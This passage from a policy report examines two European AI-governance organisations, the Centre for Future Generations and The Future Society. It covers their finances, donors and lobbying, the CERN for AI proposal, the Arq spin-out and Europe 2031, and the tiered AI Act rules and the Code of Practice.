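The founders' plan described catastrophic and existential risk as an area with "no quick wins", and listed AI, neurotechnology, biotechnology, climate engineering and quantum technologies as the fields to work on. The Centre for Future Generations has since dropped quantum technologies from the list, and its *Policy Plan 2026-2028* (2025) contains neither the word "catastrophic" nor "existential". The newer plan is about helping policymakers "anticipate and govern rapid technological change". The concern remains, since the plan still refers to "potentially dangerous frontier AI research", but a reader who first encountered the centre in 2025 could easily take it for a general technology-policy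 institute, which is a fair description of what most of its staff do.

### Staff and accounts

The centre had 35 full-time equivalent staff in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Unlike the staff figures in the Transparency Register, this covers the whole organisation. (The centre's register number is 286697151251-49, according to its *Financial information* page.) The annual report doesn't break down staff by programme, so the only way to estimate the size of the AI team is to count the names on its web page. *Advanced AI* lists eight people: the director Max Reddel, six analysts and researchers, and a senior fellow. If all but the fellow worked full time, the AI team made up about a fifth of the staff. The rest worked on biotechnology, neurotechnology and climate interventions, or in management, communications and other shared roles.

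The centre is a public-benefit charity under Dutch law and publishes its accounts on a standard form each year. The figures below for 2024 and 2025 come from its *Standard form publication requirement*, and those for 2023 come from the form it published a year earlier.

| Year | Income | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | €2,660,000 | €1,962,502 | +€697,498 |
| 2024 | €3,730,060 | €4,796,626 | −€1,066,566 |
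| 2025 | €5,416,507 | €7,121,698 | −€1,705,191 |

Income doubled in two years, but spending grew to more than three and a half times its 2023 level. The annual report lists 2025 income of €5.58 million and spending of €7.28 million, each about €0.16 million higher than in the other document. Neither document explains the difference, but the deficit is €1.7 million in both.

The deficits of 2024 and 2025 totalled €2.77 million, and the centre covered them from savings. Its continuity reserve, the money a charity keeps to survive a bad year, fell from €2.82 million at the end of 2024 to €0.46 million at the end of 2025. That drop was about €0.65 million more than the 2025 deficit, and the form includes no explanation for the difference. Cash in the bank fell from €5.07 million to €0.96 million over the same period. At each year's rate of spending, the reserve would have lasted about seven months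 at the end of 2024 and a little over three weeks at the end of 2025.

The Centre for Future Generations calls its deficit a planned use of its reserve to grow "ahead of confirmed income". That is a legitimate way to spend savings, but the centre can't run another deficit of the same size without new money. In July 2026 it wrote that it wanted to stay at its current size and find a broader set of donors.

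The Dutch form lists €4.77 million, about two-thirds of the 2025 spending, as "gifts". Most of this was probably transferred within the organisation, not granted to others. According to the policy plan, the foundation in the Netherlands funds the association in Brussels through donations, and the association employs people and runs activities there. This may also be why the form lists personnel costs of €1.97 million, while the annual report gives €3.9 million for salaries, contractors and people employed through outside firms.

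There is no published figure for the AI programme's cost. Dividing the annual report's total by 35 gives about €208,000 per full-time post, including overheads. On that basis, seven or eight people would have cost roughly €1.5 million to €1.7 million in 2025. This estimate is rough because it assumes that each programme used events, travel and management in proportion to its staff.

### Donors, and the rule on government money

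When the centre started, the Dreamery Foundation had promised it €2 million a year for five years. The governance plan doesn't specify the first year. If Dreamery paid €2 million in each year of the table, it supplied about 75% of income in 2023, 54% in 2024 and 37% in 2025. The pledge would have run out around 2026, which helps to explain the centre's interest in new donors. The policy plan also names the Tanka Foundation as an early funder but doesn't give an amount.

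Under its 2023 rule, the centre would accept no corporate donations and would not apply for government grants, to protect its independence. Its November 2025 plan is looser and rules out only "primary" funding from governments or companies. The plan doesn't define "primary", but on a natural reading a government or a company could now provide a sizeable minority of the budget. The centre lists research agencies and public institutions among the donors it hopes for. It also aims for no single donor to "ultimately" provide most of its income, but says this may take time.

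In June 2025, while the 2023 plan was still formally in force, the centre began a project on how governments could control attempts to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public body, funded it. The centre's partners were the University of Leeds and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. One of them may have applied for the grant, but either way the centre was working on government money five months before its board approved a plan that allowed it.

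The annual report thanks supporters, including the Long Term People + Planet Foundation, without stating how much each gave. The AI team also sought money for its scenarios project through Manifund, a charitable crowdfunding website. These documents don't show how much of the centre's money came from donors with a special interest in catastrophic AI risk. Dreamery provided a large share of the money and funded all the programmes, which suggests that the centre depended on such donors less than its AI work alone would imply.

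### A CERN for AI

The centre published its first report on a CERN for AI, by Juijn, Pataki, Petropoulos and Reddel of its AI team, on 4 September 2024. According to SwissCore's *CERN for AI aims to boost EU competitiveness*, the report argued that Europe was behind in computing power, lost its best researchers and had no AI companies of sufficient size. A central institution could gather people and chips in a few hubs and pursue a portfolio of research directions instead of copying the leading companies. The estimated cost was €30–35 billion over the first three years. SwissCore, which follows EU research policy for Switzerland, contrasted this plan with a more decentralised institute proposed by the Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors.

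The centre wanted the EU to spend far more than it did under existing programmes. The Commission was already funding "AI Factories", computing centres for start-ups and academics, but capped the computing investment in each at €400 million, enough for about 5,000 of the newest Nvidia processors. OpenAI and other companies were building clusters of more than 100,000. The centre's proposal would have cost about as much as eighty AI Factories.

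After the first report, officials and companies asked how the proposal would work in practice. The second report, the Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, tried to answer them in January 2025. It proposed two ways of doing research within one organisation. The first is modelled on ARPA, the American defence research agency that funded the forerunner of the internet. Programme directors with a lot of freedom choose and fund outside teams to work on a specific problem. The second uses permanent in-house teams for work that is too sensitive to spread around or needs people in the same building.

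A board of member countries would have the final say, advised by two boards of independent experts, one on whether the work still served the mission and one on scaling up and releasing systems. The first members would be countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, plus trusted research partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. The centre commissioned an analysis of legal forms from The Good Lobby, a non-profit, which favoured a Joint Undertaking. The EU can set up this type of body under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, and it can be more flexible than a department of the Commission. Most of the money would come from public contributions, and the rest from private partners, licence fees and rent for spare computing power.

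In its reports, the centre argued for this laboratory mostly on economic grounds. The January 2025 blueprint relies heavily on Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, which praised the ARPA model and came out a few days after the centre's first report. The blueprint also argues that European firms will use more AI if they can trust it. In its policy plan, the centre instead describes the laboratory as a place for potentially dangerous research "with democratic and international oversight". The two aims are compatible in principle, because a public institute can spend years making AI systems reliable and understandable, which companies racing to release products may neglect, and can also run the riskiest experiments under proper security.

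In practice, they could conflict. According to the blueprint, the laboratory should improve Europe's competitiveness "from day one" and eventually be able to push forward the world's most advanced AI. An institute with those goals, and with industrial partners and licence income to protect, would face some of the same pressure to release quickly that the centre wanted to escape. It would also add another developer at the frontier, which people who think the race itself is the danger have little reason to want, however well governed it is. The expert boards are the blueprint's main protection against this, but they would advise member governments that had just spent €30 billion and wanted results.

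The evidence for the economic argument is also weak in places. The blueprint cites a Deloitte finding that organisations which consider AI results reliable are 24% more likely to adopt the technology. That finding is unsurprising, and it doesn't show whether a new public laboratory could make AI reliable, or whether European firms would then prefer its models to American ones.

### Who put the idea on the agenda

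The Centre for Future Generations listed among its 2025 achievements that it had helped get the CERN for AI idea "onto the EU's policy agenda". In its annual report, it credited the January 2025 blueprint with helping move the idea "to the top" of that agenda.

In July 2024, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised a European AI Research Council modelled on CERN in the Political Guidelines for her second term. The centre's first report followed about seven weeks later, and SwissCore's summary of it mentioned her promise. A caption in the centre's own annual report confirms that it wrote and published both reports after she had mentioned the idea. These reports therefore didn't put the idea on the agenda, because it was already in her programme. The centre may have talked to officials before July 2024, but it doesn't claim that.

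Von der Leyen's promise was short, and somebody had to work out the institution's budget, members and legal form. The centre did this within six months and discussed the result at a workshop with Euractiv, a Brussels news outlet. In February 2025, Italy's main financial newspaper ran a full article on the centre's cost estimate. All this probably kept the idea alive and gave it some detail, but the project's later history suggests that the Commission used little of that detail.

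### RAISE and the Frontier AI Initiative

Von der Leyen's research council became RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe), which the Commission announced in 2025. When the Commission asked for comments, the centre submitted a version of its own blueprint as its *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI*. It proposed that RAISE have a central hub with elite researchers and its own computing power, alongside ARPA-style programmes across Europe. It also wanted RAISE to be independent of the Commission, so that it could pay competitive salaries and avoid the usual procedures. The centre suggested that RAISE become the main user of the public share of computing power in the planned "gigafactories", much larger successors of the AI Factories.

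Most of the submission is about science and industry, but some of it reflects the concerns of an AI-risk group. The centre wanted RAISE to start with the trustworthiness of general-purpose models and move towards applications later. It also suggested research on security features inside AI chips, such as location tracking and privacy-preserving monitoring of how much a chip is used, which governments could use to check whether others were keeping to a future international agreement on AI.

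The Commission's strategy came out in October 2025. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President, described it as a step towards a CERN for AI. The centre was disappointed. In a press release of 9 October, *the RAISE trilemma*, Reddel complained that the strategy was "trying to do too many things at once". He argued that the EU should choose between helping academics get computing power, setting up an ARPA-style agency, and building a real frontier laboratory with its own staff. This was a fair criticism, though a little inconsistent with the centre's own blueprint, which had combined ARPA-style programmes and an in-house laboratory in one institution.

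France, Germany and the Commission then announced a separate Frontier AI Initiative, a public-private non-profit to develop advanced models. The centre welcomed it warmly in its paper *Frontier AI initiative*, citing the project's high ambitions, funding, non-profit structure, openness to partners outside the EU and timetable, which planned a launch in the first quarter of 2026. It asked the founders to define the mission precisely, share resources fairly between countries, protect sensitive research from spies, find a leader with both scientific and political skill, and avoid decisions by consensus.

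While looking for somebody willing to build its design, the centre had by now kept the design almost unchanged but switched the institution at its core. Its earlier submission placed the central laboratory in RAISE. In the paper on the Frontier AI Initiative, RAISE only "could help coordinate" existing research, and the new initiative would do the in-house work on dangerous or secret matters.

RAISE has remained far smaller than the proposed €30 billion laboratory. By October 2026, it had three online platforms and a scheme in which companies and foundations pledge computing power, software, data or training to researchers, as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*. Nvidia, Google DeepMind, Mistral and the Novo Nordisk Foundation were among the first to pledge. CERN, the physics laboratory, is also taking part, through a partnership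 with Mistral to build a large AI model for physics. These may all be useful to scientists, but they rely partly on gifts from the companies that the proposed laboratory was supposed to make Europe less dependent on.

### Five scenarios and a request for a second Draghi report

The AI team's other work aimed to prepare governments for fast progress in AI. In June 2025 it published *Advanced AI: possible futures*, five interactive scenarios of how AI could change society. They range from slower progress to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster. The team did not try to predict which was most likely. It wanted officials to test a policy they were considering against all five scenarios and see where it failed. The team also planned a quantitative model and a dashboard to accompany the scenarios.

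Such exercises have a clear advantage over a single forecast, because a policy that works only if AI develops in one particular way is risky. The people who write them also have a lot of freedom to choose which futures to include. The centre presented the project to governments as a neutral test of policies, while the appeal to donors on Manifund said it would build "awareness and urgency among European policymakers". Both descriptions can be honest, but the second is a reason to check whether the mild scenarios received as much care as the dramatic ones.

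The Centre for Future Generations says in its annual report that the Commission's 2025 Strategic Foresight Report later referred to some of the thinking about effects on jobs, but it gives no page number or quotation. If this is accurate, it shows that the Commission's foresight staff read the work. A citation on jobs would still be weak evidence that the scenarios changed a policy.

Kai Zenner, the parliamentary adviser who had judged FLI's staff pragmatic but sometimes too worried, is more generous about the centre in its annual report: "No one else is using foresight for digital policymaking—and we desperately need it." The centre chose the quotation for a page of endorsements, so it deserves less weight than his remarks about FLI to a journalist. It still suggests that the centre offered something people inside the Parliament wanted.

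The team's most ambitious publication of 2025 was *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025), released on 16 December jointly with RAND Europe, the European arm of the American research institute RAND. Its eleven authors, four of them from the centre, defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. They considered it plausible that such systems would arrive between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier, but stressed that the uncertainty was substantial.

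The main recommendation in the executive summary of *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* is that the President of the Commission order an "AGI Preparedness Report" with the authority, breadth and urgency of Draghi's. This was a clever request because a report costs almost nothing, nobody has to agree on when AGI will come, and Draghi had shown that a report by the right person can dominate EU debate for years. It also postpones the hard part, which is deciding what Europe should do.

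The Centre for Future Generations published a separate study of AI preparedness, with David Janků as lead author. To make Europe less dependent on others, the centre recommended AI-based defences against cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, a high-security data centre under European control, and a full map of Europe's strengths and weaknesses in semiconductors. It also proposed research into making AI models safer to release openly. The centre describes these options as "robust", probably in the scenario-planning sense that they would be worthwhile in several different futures. Better cyber defence is useful whether AI progress slows down or accelerates sharply. The case for a sovereign data centre is less obvious, since it would be an expensive mistake if progress stalled.

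### The move to Arq

In November 2025 the board of the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) approved a three-year plan in which the AI programme still centred on a CERN for AI. Within about seven months, the board had decided to transfer the "current Advanced AI portfolio" to Arq, a new, financially and operationally independent foundation under Max Reddel. The announcement, *CFG's Advanced AI programme finds a new home*, presents the decision as a result of success. The centre argued that preparing for AGI had gone from a niche concern to a mainstream priority in the EU institutions, and that such a fast-moving field deserved its own organisation.

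The accounts suggest that money may have been another motive for the spin-out, though the announcement doesn't mention it. The centre had nearly used up its reserve, and on the rough estimate above, its AI team cost about as much as the 2025 deficit. Donors interested in AI may also prefer an organisation that works only on AI to one that also studies brain implants and artificial clouds. But the finances may have mattered less than this suggests, because any donors who funded the AI work presumably left with the team.

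At least four of the eight people on the centre's AI page now work at Arq. Besides Reddel, they include Daan Juijn, Arq's director of research, and Alex Petropoulos, its chief of staff, according to Europe 2031's *About* (2026). *Future-Proofing Europe*, the Brussels AGI Collective's invitation to a talk on Janků's preparedness report, shows that he has moved there too. All four helped write the January 2025 blueprint, so the centre has lost most of the people who designed its CERN for AI.

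Much about Arq is still missing from the public documents. The centre calls it a foundation and Europe 2031 describes it as a Brussels-based think tank, but neither gives its country of registration, staff size, budget or donors. "Financially independent" rules out continued control by the centre, but Arq could still have received a starting grant from the centre or the centre's philanthropic funders. The Transparency Register may not provide these details soon, since new organisations can postpone reporting their financial figures.

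It is also a little unclear what the centre keeps. It said in the announcement that it would continue to work on AI along with its other subjects, and its annual report of July 2026 still lists Advanced AI as one of four programmes. The report describes a somewhat different agenda from the old one, about how much an AI system should be allowed to decide for itself and who should supervise it, in areas from welfare payments to military targeting. The centre also has an Enforcement Tracker, which collects evidence on how the EU applies its digital laws, including the AI Act. Another project looks at how data centres can get enough electricity without locking Europe into fossil fuels. Most of this is about AI already in use or under construction, so the work on catastrophic risk seems to have gone largely to Arq. The annual report doesn't mention Arq, although it devotes a page to the achievements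 of the team that left.

### Europe 2031

Europe 2031, Arq's first prominent project, is a story of about 18,000 words published on 11 June 2026. A group that included Juijn and Petropoulos wrote it in a personal capacity, mostly in their free time, and Arq paid for expenses such as the website and translations. The story follows the format of AI 2027, an American scenario about rapid AI progress.

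The story follows a Commission official who can't get her superiors to take AI seriously and a European who founds a successful start-up in Silicon Valley. It begins in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek releases a strong model. Over the following years, Europe's shortfall in computing power compared with the United States grows from about 16 gigawatts to more than 200. By 2031, Washington can threaten to cut Europe off, and Europe yields to its demand to give up control of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines needed for advanced chips.

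The paper's remedies include much faster permits for data centres, a coalition of middle powers such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, and Danish-style labour laws that combine easy dismissal with generous unemployment benefits. The most controversial is a partnership with American cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which would build data centres in Europe in return for guarantees of access.

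This differs sharply from the blueprint of January 2025, which took DeepSeek's success as a sign that a newcomer with good ideas could still catch up. Juijn, an author of both texts, still wanted Europe to support some bold research projects in Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*. But he thought Europe was now so far behind in building leading language models that it should assume "we have lost that competition". The change of mind is easy to defend after seventeen months of enormous American spending on data centres, and it leaves little of the case for a European laboratory at the frontier.

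The story barely mentions catastrophic risk. In the accompanying notes, the authors say they left it out deliberately, and that they see a serious chance of advanced AI going badly wrong, in the worst case with human extinction. They believe Europe can do nothing about such risks without power of its own. Juijn applied this argument to the AI Act, which relies on American companies obeying it because they don't want to lose European customers. If computing power becomes scarce, companies will have more customers than they can serve, and they may drop those under the strictest rules.

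If he is right, every Brussels group asking the AI Office for strict enforcement has a serious problem. His argument gained some support two days after the story was published, when the American government demanded that Anthropic block foreigners from its latest Fable model (Schaefer, 2026, *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive*). In the story, nothing similar happens until 2029. The demand had nothing to do with European rules, but it showed how quickly access can end.

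It gave less support to the proposed remedy. An American company's data centre in Europe remains subject to American law, and the Commission had warned that "sovereign" cloud services from American firms don't solve this problem. According to Schaefer, Juijn answered that Europe could, in the worst case, cut the power to data centres on its own soil. That would be a real threat to their owners, but carrying it out would also shut down computing power that Europe needed, which was why it had let them build there.

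Risto Uuk of FLI was among the sharpest critics. Speaking to Schaefer around a conference on AI risk in Leuven, he rejected copying the American model "because of the safety consequences" and complained that the story ignored successes such as the Code of Practice. Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, thought that partnerships with American firms would give Europe a false sense of security, and preferred that it build on its strengths in chip-making equipment and specialised AI. Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute Europe thought the story unfairly portrayed officials as ignorant. Nicole Lemke of the think tank Interface was more sympathetic, and said that European policymakers had dismissed the competition at the frontier without admitting how big a risk that was.

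Uuk and Juijn both take the possibility of an AI catastrophe seriously and support the Code of Practice, but they disagree about what makes it work. Uuk sees the Code as evidence that Europe can already influence the companies that build the most powerful models, and thinks a rush to build data centres would put safety at risk. Juijn expects that influence to fade unless Europe has something the companies can't do without.

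## The Future Society's European team

The Future Society, an American non-profit with a small European team, works on both of these concerns. It wants the AI Office to enforce the AI Act in full, and writes about Europe's dependence on foreign AI. In 2023 it proposed that the most capable general-purpose models carry the heaviest duties, and that regulators identify these models by the computing power used to train them. The final Act does roughly this. But other people were discussing the same ideas that autumn, and the public evidence doesn't show that negotiators took them from The Future Society.

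### From civic debates to advanced AI

The Future Society celebrated its tenth anniversary in 2024. It joined the EU's Transparency Register on 11 September 2018, more than two and a half years before the Commission proposed the AI Act. It probably registered then because it was holding an event in the European Parliament two weeks later with the Dutch MEP Marietje Schaake. The event presented the results of a seven-month online debate about AI. According to the invitation, *A Global Civic Debate on Governing the Rise of Artificial Intelligence*, more than 2,000 people took part in the debate, in five languages.

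At that time the organisation had some features of a consultancy. Two-thirds of its 2019 income came from paid services, according to the US tax filings in ProPublica's *Future Society Inc*. According to its page on international work, it wrote a report with the World Bank, helped run a yearly AI roundtable in Dubai and, in 2021, worked with the bank Société Générale and its African branches on responsible AI.

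Donations then replaced fees as the main source of income, making up 94% of the total in 2020. Total income rose from about $0.76 million in 2021 to $2.09 million in 2022. According to its register entry, The Future Society began focusing on advanced AI systems in 2023, the year after this jump. New donors may have paid for the change of direction, or the money may have let staff do more of what they already wanted to do. The second explanation has some support because the organisation says it had been researching general-purpose AI since about 2021, when the draft Act appeared.

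### A European team with a Boston address

In September 2024, The Future Society's register entry (number 473310732515-30) listed the same Boston address for its head office and its EU office, according to LobbyFacts' *The Future Society*. The group declared four people working on EU policy: the executive director, the director for European AI governance, a senior associate and an analyst. One spent 75% of their time on it, two spent 50% and one spent 25%, for a total of 2 FTE. FLI declared 3.25 FTE eight months later.

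The Future Society's more recent descriptions of itself don't settle whether it has a Brussels office. Its *Press Room* page places it "in the US and Europe". In August 2026, *AI Governance Roles, European Team* (2026) advertised for analysts, associates and senior associates to work remotely within the EU or in Brussels, and called living in Brussels "a plus". If the organisation ran its European work from a Brussels office, it would probably have required staff to live there, so the team is more likely spread over several countries.

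The advertisement also referred to "scaling up" the European work, so the team may well have grown beyond the four people it had in 2024. The salaries ranged from €53,900 for an analyst to €91,500 for a senior associate. Assuming, as for FLI above, that a full-time post costs €100,000 with overheads, the 2 FTE in 2024 cost about €200,000, roughly a ninth of the organisation's spending that year.

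The Future Society's executive director, Nicolas Moës, is an economist who worked at the Brussels economic think tank Bruegel and then directed the organisation's EU work before taking over the whole organisation. He also represents Belgium on the European committee that writes technical standards for AI, according to the World Economic Forum's *Nicolas Moës* profile. This role may matter more than any position paper, because the standards will eventually replace the Code of Practice. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, on FLI's website about the AI Act, gives August 2027 as the earliest expected date for the standards on general-purpose models.

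Emily Gillett directed the European work in 2024. The OECD's profile of Yohann Ralle now lists him in that role. He was previously France's deputy national coordinator for AI and helped run a national strategy worth more than €1.2 billion. The profile says his task is to advance Europe's "AI sovereignty and safety agenda", and a good part of the team's recent publications is about sovereignty.

### Five donors paid for nearly everything

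The Future Society declared a budget of €1,990,992 for 2023 and named five donors.

| Donor, 2023 | Amount | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| DALHAP Investments Limited | €750,000 | 37.7% |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | €377,000 | 18.9% |
| Future of Life Institute | €365,000 | 18.3% |
| Laidir Foundation | €274,000 | 13.8% |
| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | €155,000 | 7.8% |
| All five | €1,921,000 | 96.5% |

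The McGovern Foundation gave less than 10% of the budget, so the rules did not require The Future Society to name it, but the organisation did so anyway. The list still doesn't make clear whose money most of this was. DALHAP is a limited company, and the entry doesn't identify its owners. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation manages charitable funds for many individual donors, so naming it doesn't show which of them chose The Future Society. American grant records add only the purpose of the Laidir grant. Cause IQ's *The Future Society* lists $300,000 from Laidir to "improve AI governance", which matches the sum in euros.

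In 2023 FLI supplied 18% of The Future Society's budget while both groups were lobbying on the rules for general-purpose models, so an official who heard from both was not hearing from two fully independent organisations. Their positions differed, however. In July 2023 FLI's Brakel and Uuk warned against separate rules for foundation models, and two months later The Future Society proposed a scheme that treated models separately from the products that other firms build on them.

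The "budget" in the register is really income. It corresponds to the $2.17 million of revenue in the American tax filing, while spending in 2023 was only $1.19 million. DALHAP's contribution alone would have covered about two-thirds of that spending. The pattern continued in 2024:

| Year | Income | Spending | Net assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $755,388 | $725,188 | $156,416 |
| 2022 | $2,090,712 | $1,075,832 | $1,171,296 |
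| 2023 | $2,173,381 | $1,193,671 | $2,151,982 |
| 2024 | $3,406,697 | $1,927,009 | $3,630,507 |

At the end of 2024, The Future Society had enough savings to operate for almost two years at that year's rate of spending without new income. Savings on this scale make a small group less vulnerable to losing a single donor, which matters when one donor provides more than a third of its money. The Centre for Future Generations, which has a much larger staff, had enough for about three weeks at the end of 2025.

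The tax filings don't name the 2024 donors. Kindora's *FUTURE SOCIETY INC*, a database built from American grant records, lists two grants totalling $1.8 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and much smaller sums from others, including $126,000 from the Vanguard Charitable Endowment Program and $47,000 from Founders Pledge, a charity for entrepreneurs. It gives no years, and its figures need some caution. Its headline total of $4.5 million is about twice the sum of the grants it lists, and it shows only $155,000 from FLI, less than half of what The Future Society declared for 2023 alone. If the $1.8 million is right, the community foundation has given much more than the 2023 table suggests.

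### Six meetings with the Commission

LobbyFacts lists seven meetings between The Future Society and senior Commission staff up to September 2024. Two of the entries, both dated 24 August 2022, have the same official, subject and format, and differ only in how the Commission described the portfolio. LobbyFacts warns that a meeting can appear twice when the Commission edits its details, so the true number is almost certainly six.

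| Date | Subject | Official, and the Commissioner's office listed | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 August 2022 | Strategic foresight | Dimitri Lorenzani, Šefčovič | Online |
| 6 October 2023 | AI Act | Werner Stengg, Jourová | Online |
| 23 November 2023 | AI Act | Maurits-Jan Prinz, Breton | Online |
| 30 November 2023 | AI Act | Werner Stengg, Jourová | Online |
| 11 March 2024 | Implementing the Act and setting up the AI Office | Werner Stengg, Vestager | Online |
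| 27 June 2024 | Governance and implementation of the Act | Werner Stengg, Vestager | Brussels |

The October meeting took place nine days after The Future Society published its main proposal, and the two November meetings took place in the last weeks before the political deal. In 2024, discussion turned to the office that would enforce the agreed rules.

The six meetings were spread across four Commissioners' offices, but four of the five on AI were with one person, Werner Stengg, whom the Commission listed first under Jourová and then under Vestager. Only one of the six was in person, which shows that a group could get this kind of access without a Brussels office.

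In November 2023, Parliament and Council had to agree on the text, so they were the institutions to persuade, not the Commission. Commission officials were still worth meeting because they took part in the talks and drafted compromises. But the list leaves out The Future Society's contacts with MEPs and national governments, and it doesn't show what anyone did after a call.

### Three tiers in the proposal, two in the Act

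The Future Society published *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown*, its blueprint for regulating general-purpose AI, on 27 September 2023. The blueprint divided the field into three tiers.

The lowest tier consisted of generative AI systems, the products that firms build on top of models, with more than 400 providers at the time. The middle tier was "Type-I" general-purpose models, with about 14 providers, and the top tier was cutting-edge "Type-II" models, with about 10. Six companies had models of both types, so the two upper tiers covered about 18 companies. Type-II providers would have to meet every requirement on the list, Type-I providers only some, and providers of generative AI systems even fewer.

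The blueprint sorted models into tiers by the generality of their capabilities, which it treated as a fairly good predictor of risk. Because generality is hard to measure, it proposed using training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, as a stand-in until a better measure was available. Compute is also practical because it is a major cost that companies have to plan for, so they know in advance which tier their next model will fall into.

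The measure has two obvious weaknesses. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, which The Future Society partly dealt with by asking for regular updates to the measure. A small model trained only on biological data could also be dangerous without being general, which is a problem for any scheme that uses generality to predict risk.

Google (2023) criticised the measure on different grounds in an informal paper that October. If there had to be an extra tier, Google wanted regulators to define it by how models perform in tests, "not compute, user number or training data". It also wanted voluntary codes to settle the details. Performance is closer to what regulators care about, but nobody can test a model before it exists, and the result depends on who chooses the tests.

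The Act combined the two approaches. It sorts models into two tiers using a training-compute threshold of 10^25, much as The Future Society had proposed. It leaves most of the detail to a voluntary code, which is close to what Google had wanted. Separate transparency rules for systems that generate text, images or sound roughly correspond to The Future Society's lowest tier.

Google's paper weakens the case that The Future Society invented the tiered approach. It describes the approach as a way to reconcile the positions of Parliament and Council, so negotiators were already considering it. Compute thresholds weren't unusual either, since the American government adopted one in an executive order at the end of October 2023. The provider counts and detailed list of duties in The Future Society's blueprint may have helped negotiators a few weeks before their deadline, but that is a smaller contribution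 than supplying the idea.

The single upper tier has since drawn criticism too. The Regulatory Review's *Responsible Enforcement Will Be Critical to AI Act's Impact* (2024) summarised research that called the systemic-risk category "vague and complex" and proposed replacing it with three levels of risk.

### The AI Office and the Code

In its American tax filing for 2023, The Future Society said it had recommended a European AI Office, a mechanism for dialogue between developers and authorities, and rules for general-purpose AI. The AI Office exists, but the Parliament had included one in its position by June 2023, so the idea already had powerful supporters. The Act doesn't set up a dialogue mechanism under that name, though the drafting of the Code and a later taskforce of its signatories have probably served part of the same purpose.

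After negotiators reached a deal on the EU AI Act, The Future Society urged governments and MEPs to vote for it. *TFS supports the approval of the EU AI Act* (30 January 2024) warned that a new law would take at least two more years, and praised the panel of independent experts that would develop ways to evaluate powerful models. Most of the statement was about European values, fundamental rights and legal certainty for small firms, with little about catastrophic risk. FLI had written for Brussels in much the same way.

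The organisation then contributed to the debate on the Code of Practice with an opinion article in autumn 2024 and five recommendations on the third draft, presented as a preliminary analysis. Its more developed criticism came after the Code was final and concerned a phrase that the drafters used for some of the most important duties without explaining how to apply it.

### Who decides what "state of the art" means

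Companies that sign the Code's Safety and Security chapter must use "state of the art" methods when they evaluate models and when they work out how a model could cause harm. The Code defines the phrase as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology. The drafters chose such wording so that the duties would become stricter as the science improved, without a rewrite of the Code. They did not specify who decides where the forefront is.

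*Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, 2026) proposed an answer. The Future Society produced this memo with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, after an October 2025 workshop. Its 17 authors include Risto Uuk of FLI and Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, so it is close to a joint position of several groups in the field.

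Their main argument is that "state of the art" must mean more than "best practice". A method becomes best practice when companies accept it. Under the memo's definition, it becomes state of the art only if the wider expert community supports it through peer review, independent reproduction or structured expert judgement. Anyone, including a university or an NGO, can therefore advance the standard.

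Suppose a university team develops a better test of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, and two other laboratories reproduce the results. If companies set the standard, each can ignore the test until its competitors adopt it. Under the memo's approach, the team could send its evidence to the AI Office, which could declare the test the new state of the art. Companies that had signed the Code would then have to use a test at least as good.

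A method would have to meet three criteria, which The Future Society's own summary of the memo (2026) sets out:

- **Availability.** Companies can actually use it. Its inventors may keep some details secret if publication would be dangerous.
- **Proportionality.** It offers good protection for the effort it takes. Where risks are high or uncertain, regulators may ask for more, even at greater cost.
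- **Verifiability.** Outsiders can check the claims made for it.

The AI Office would look for gaps in current practice, collect evidence from anyone who could fill them, assess the results, and announce any change. The authors asked the office to publish guidance, open secure channels for submitting evidence, give the Scientific Panel a formal role in disputes, regularly consult existing expert networks, and keep a register of state-of-the-art measures, with restricted access to sensitive parts.

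The proposal fills a gap, because a duty that depends on an undefined phrase is hard to enforce, and a company accused of falling short could point out that its competitors do the same. But the second criterion is looser than it looks. The risks of frontier models are nearly always uncertain, so the exception that allows costlier measures could easily become the rule. Companies also signed a voluntary code on the understanding that it would give them legal certainty. If outside experts can raise its demands at any time, some may choose to prove compliance another way.

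The authors also have an interest in the outcome, since groups like theirs would gain a formal way to propose new duties. They leave the final decision to the AI Office, which limits this problem but gives more work to an office with few staff to spare. The adopted Code contains the phrase and the definition, but not the assessment procedure or the register.

### Sovereignty and its open questions

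The Future Society's list of publications includes several 2026 papers by its small European team, on a wide range of subjects that had little to do with the Code. In February the team argued that ChatGPT is partly a search engine and partly a platform, and should carry the heaviest duties under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. In March it counted 96 Commission initiatives on AI and asked for clearer budgets. In May it criticised how the AI Act deals with AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

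In April, *Beware of Geeks Bearing Gifts* mapped Europe's dependence on others for frontier AI. A memo on the planned gigafactories followed in May. In August, two months after Europe 2031 had called for American data centres on European soil, The Future Society set out the benefits that supporters claim for such computing capacity and the open questions on which those claims depend. Its treatment was more cautious than Arq's, and probably more useful to an official deciding whether to pay for the capacity.

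### Warnings across borders

If an AI system causes serious damage in one country, the authorities there have no agreed way to decide whom to warn abroad. The AI Act requires incident reports that go to the AI Office, but it doesn't create a channel for the AI Office and the US and Japanese governments to routinely warn each other.

In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) found that regulators had begun to require incident reports, but that no working criteria existed for deciding which incidents needed international coordination. They proposed common criteria that each country could apply within its own law. Caio Machado, one of the six authors, works for The Future Society.

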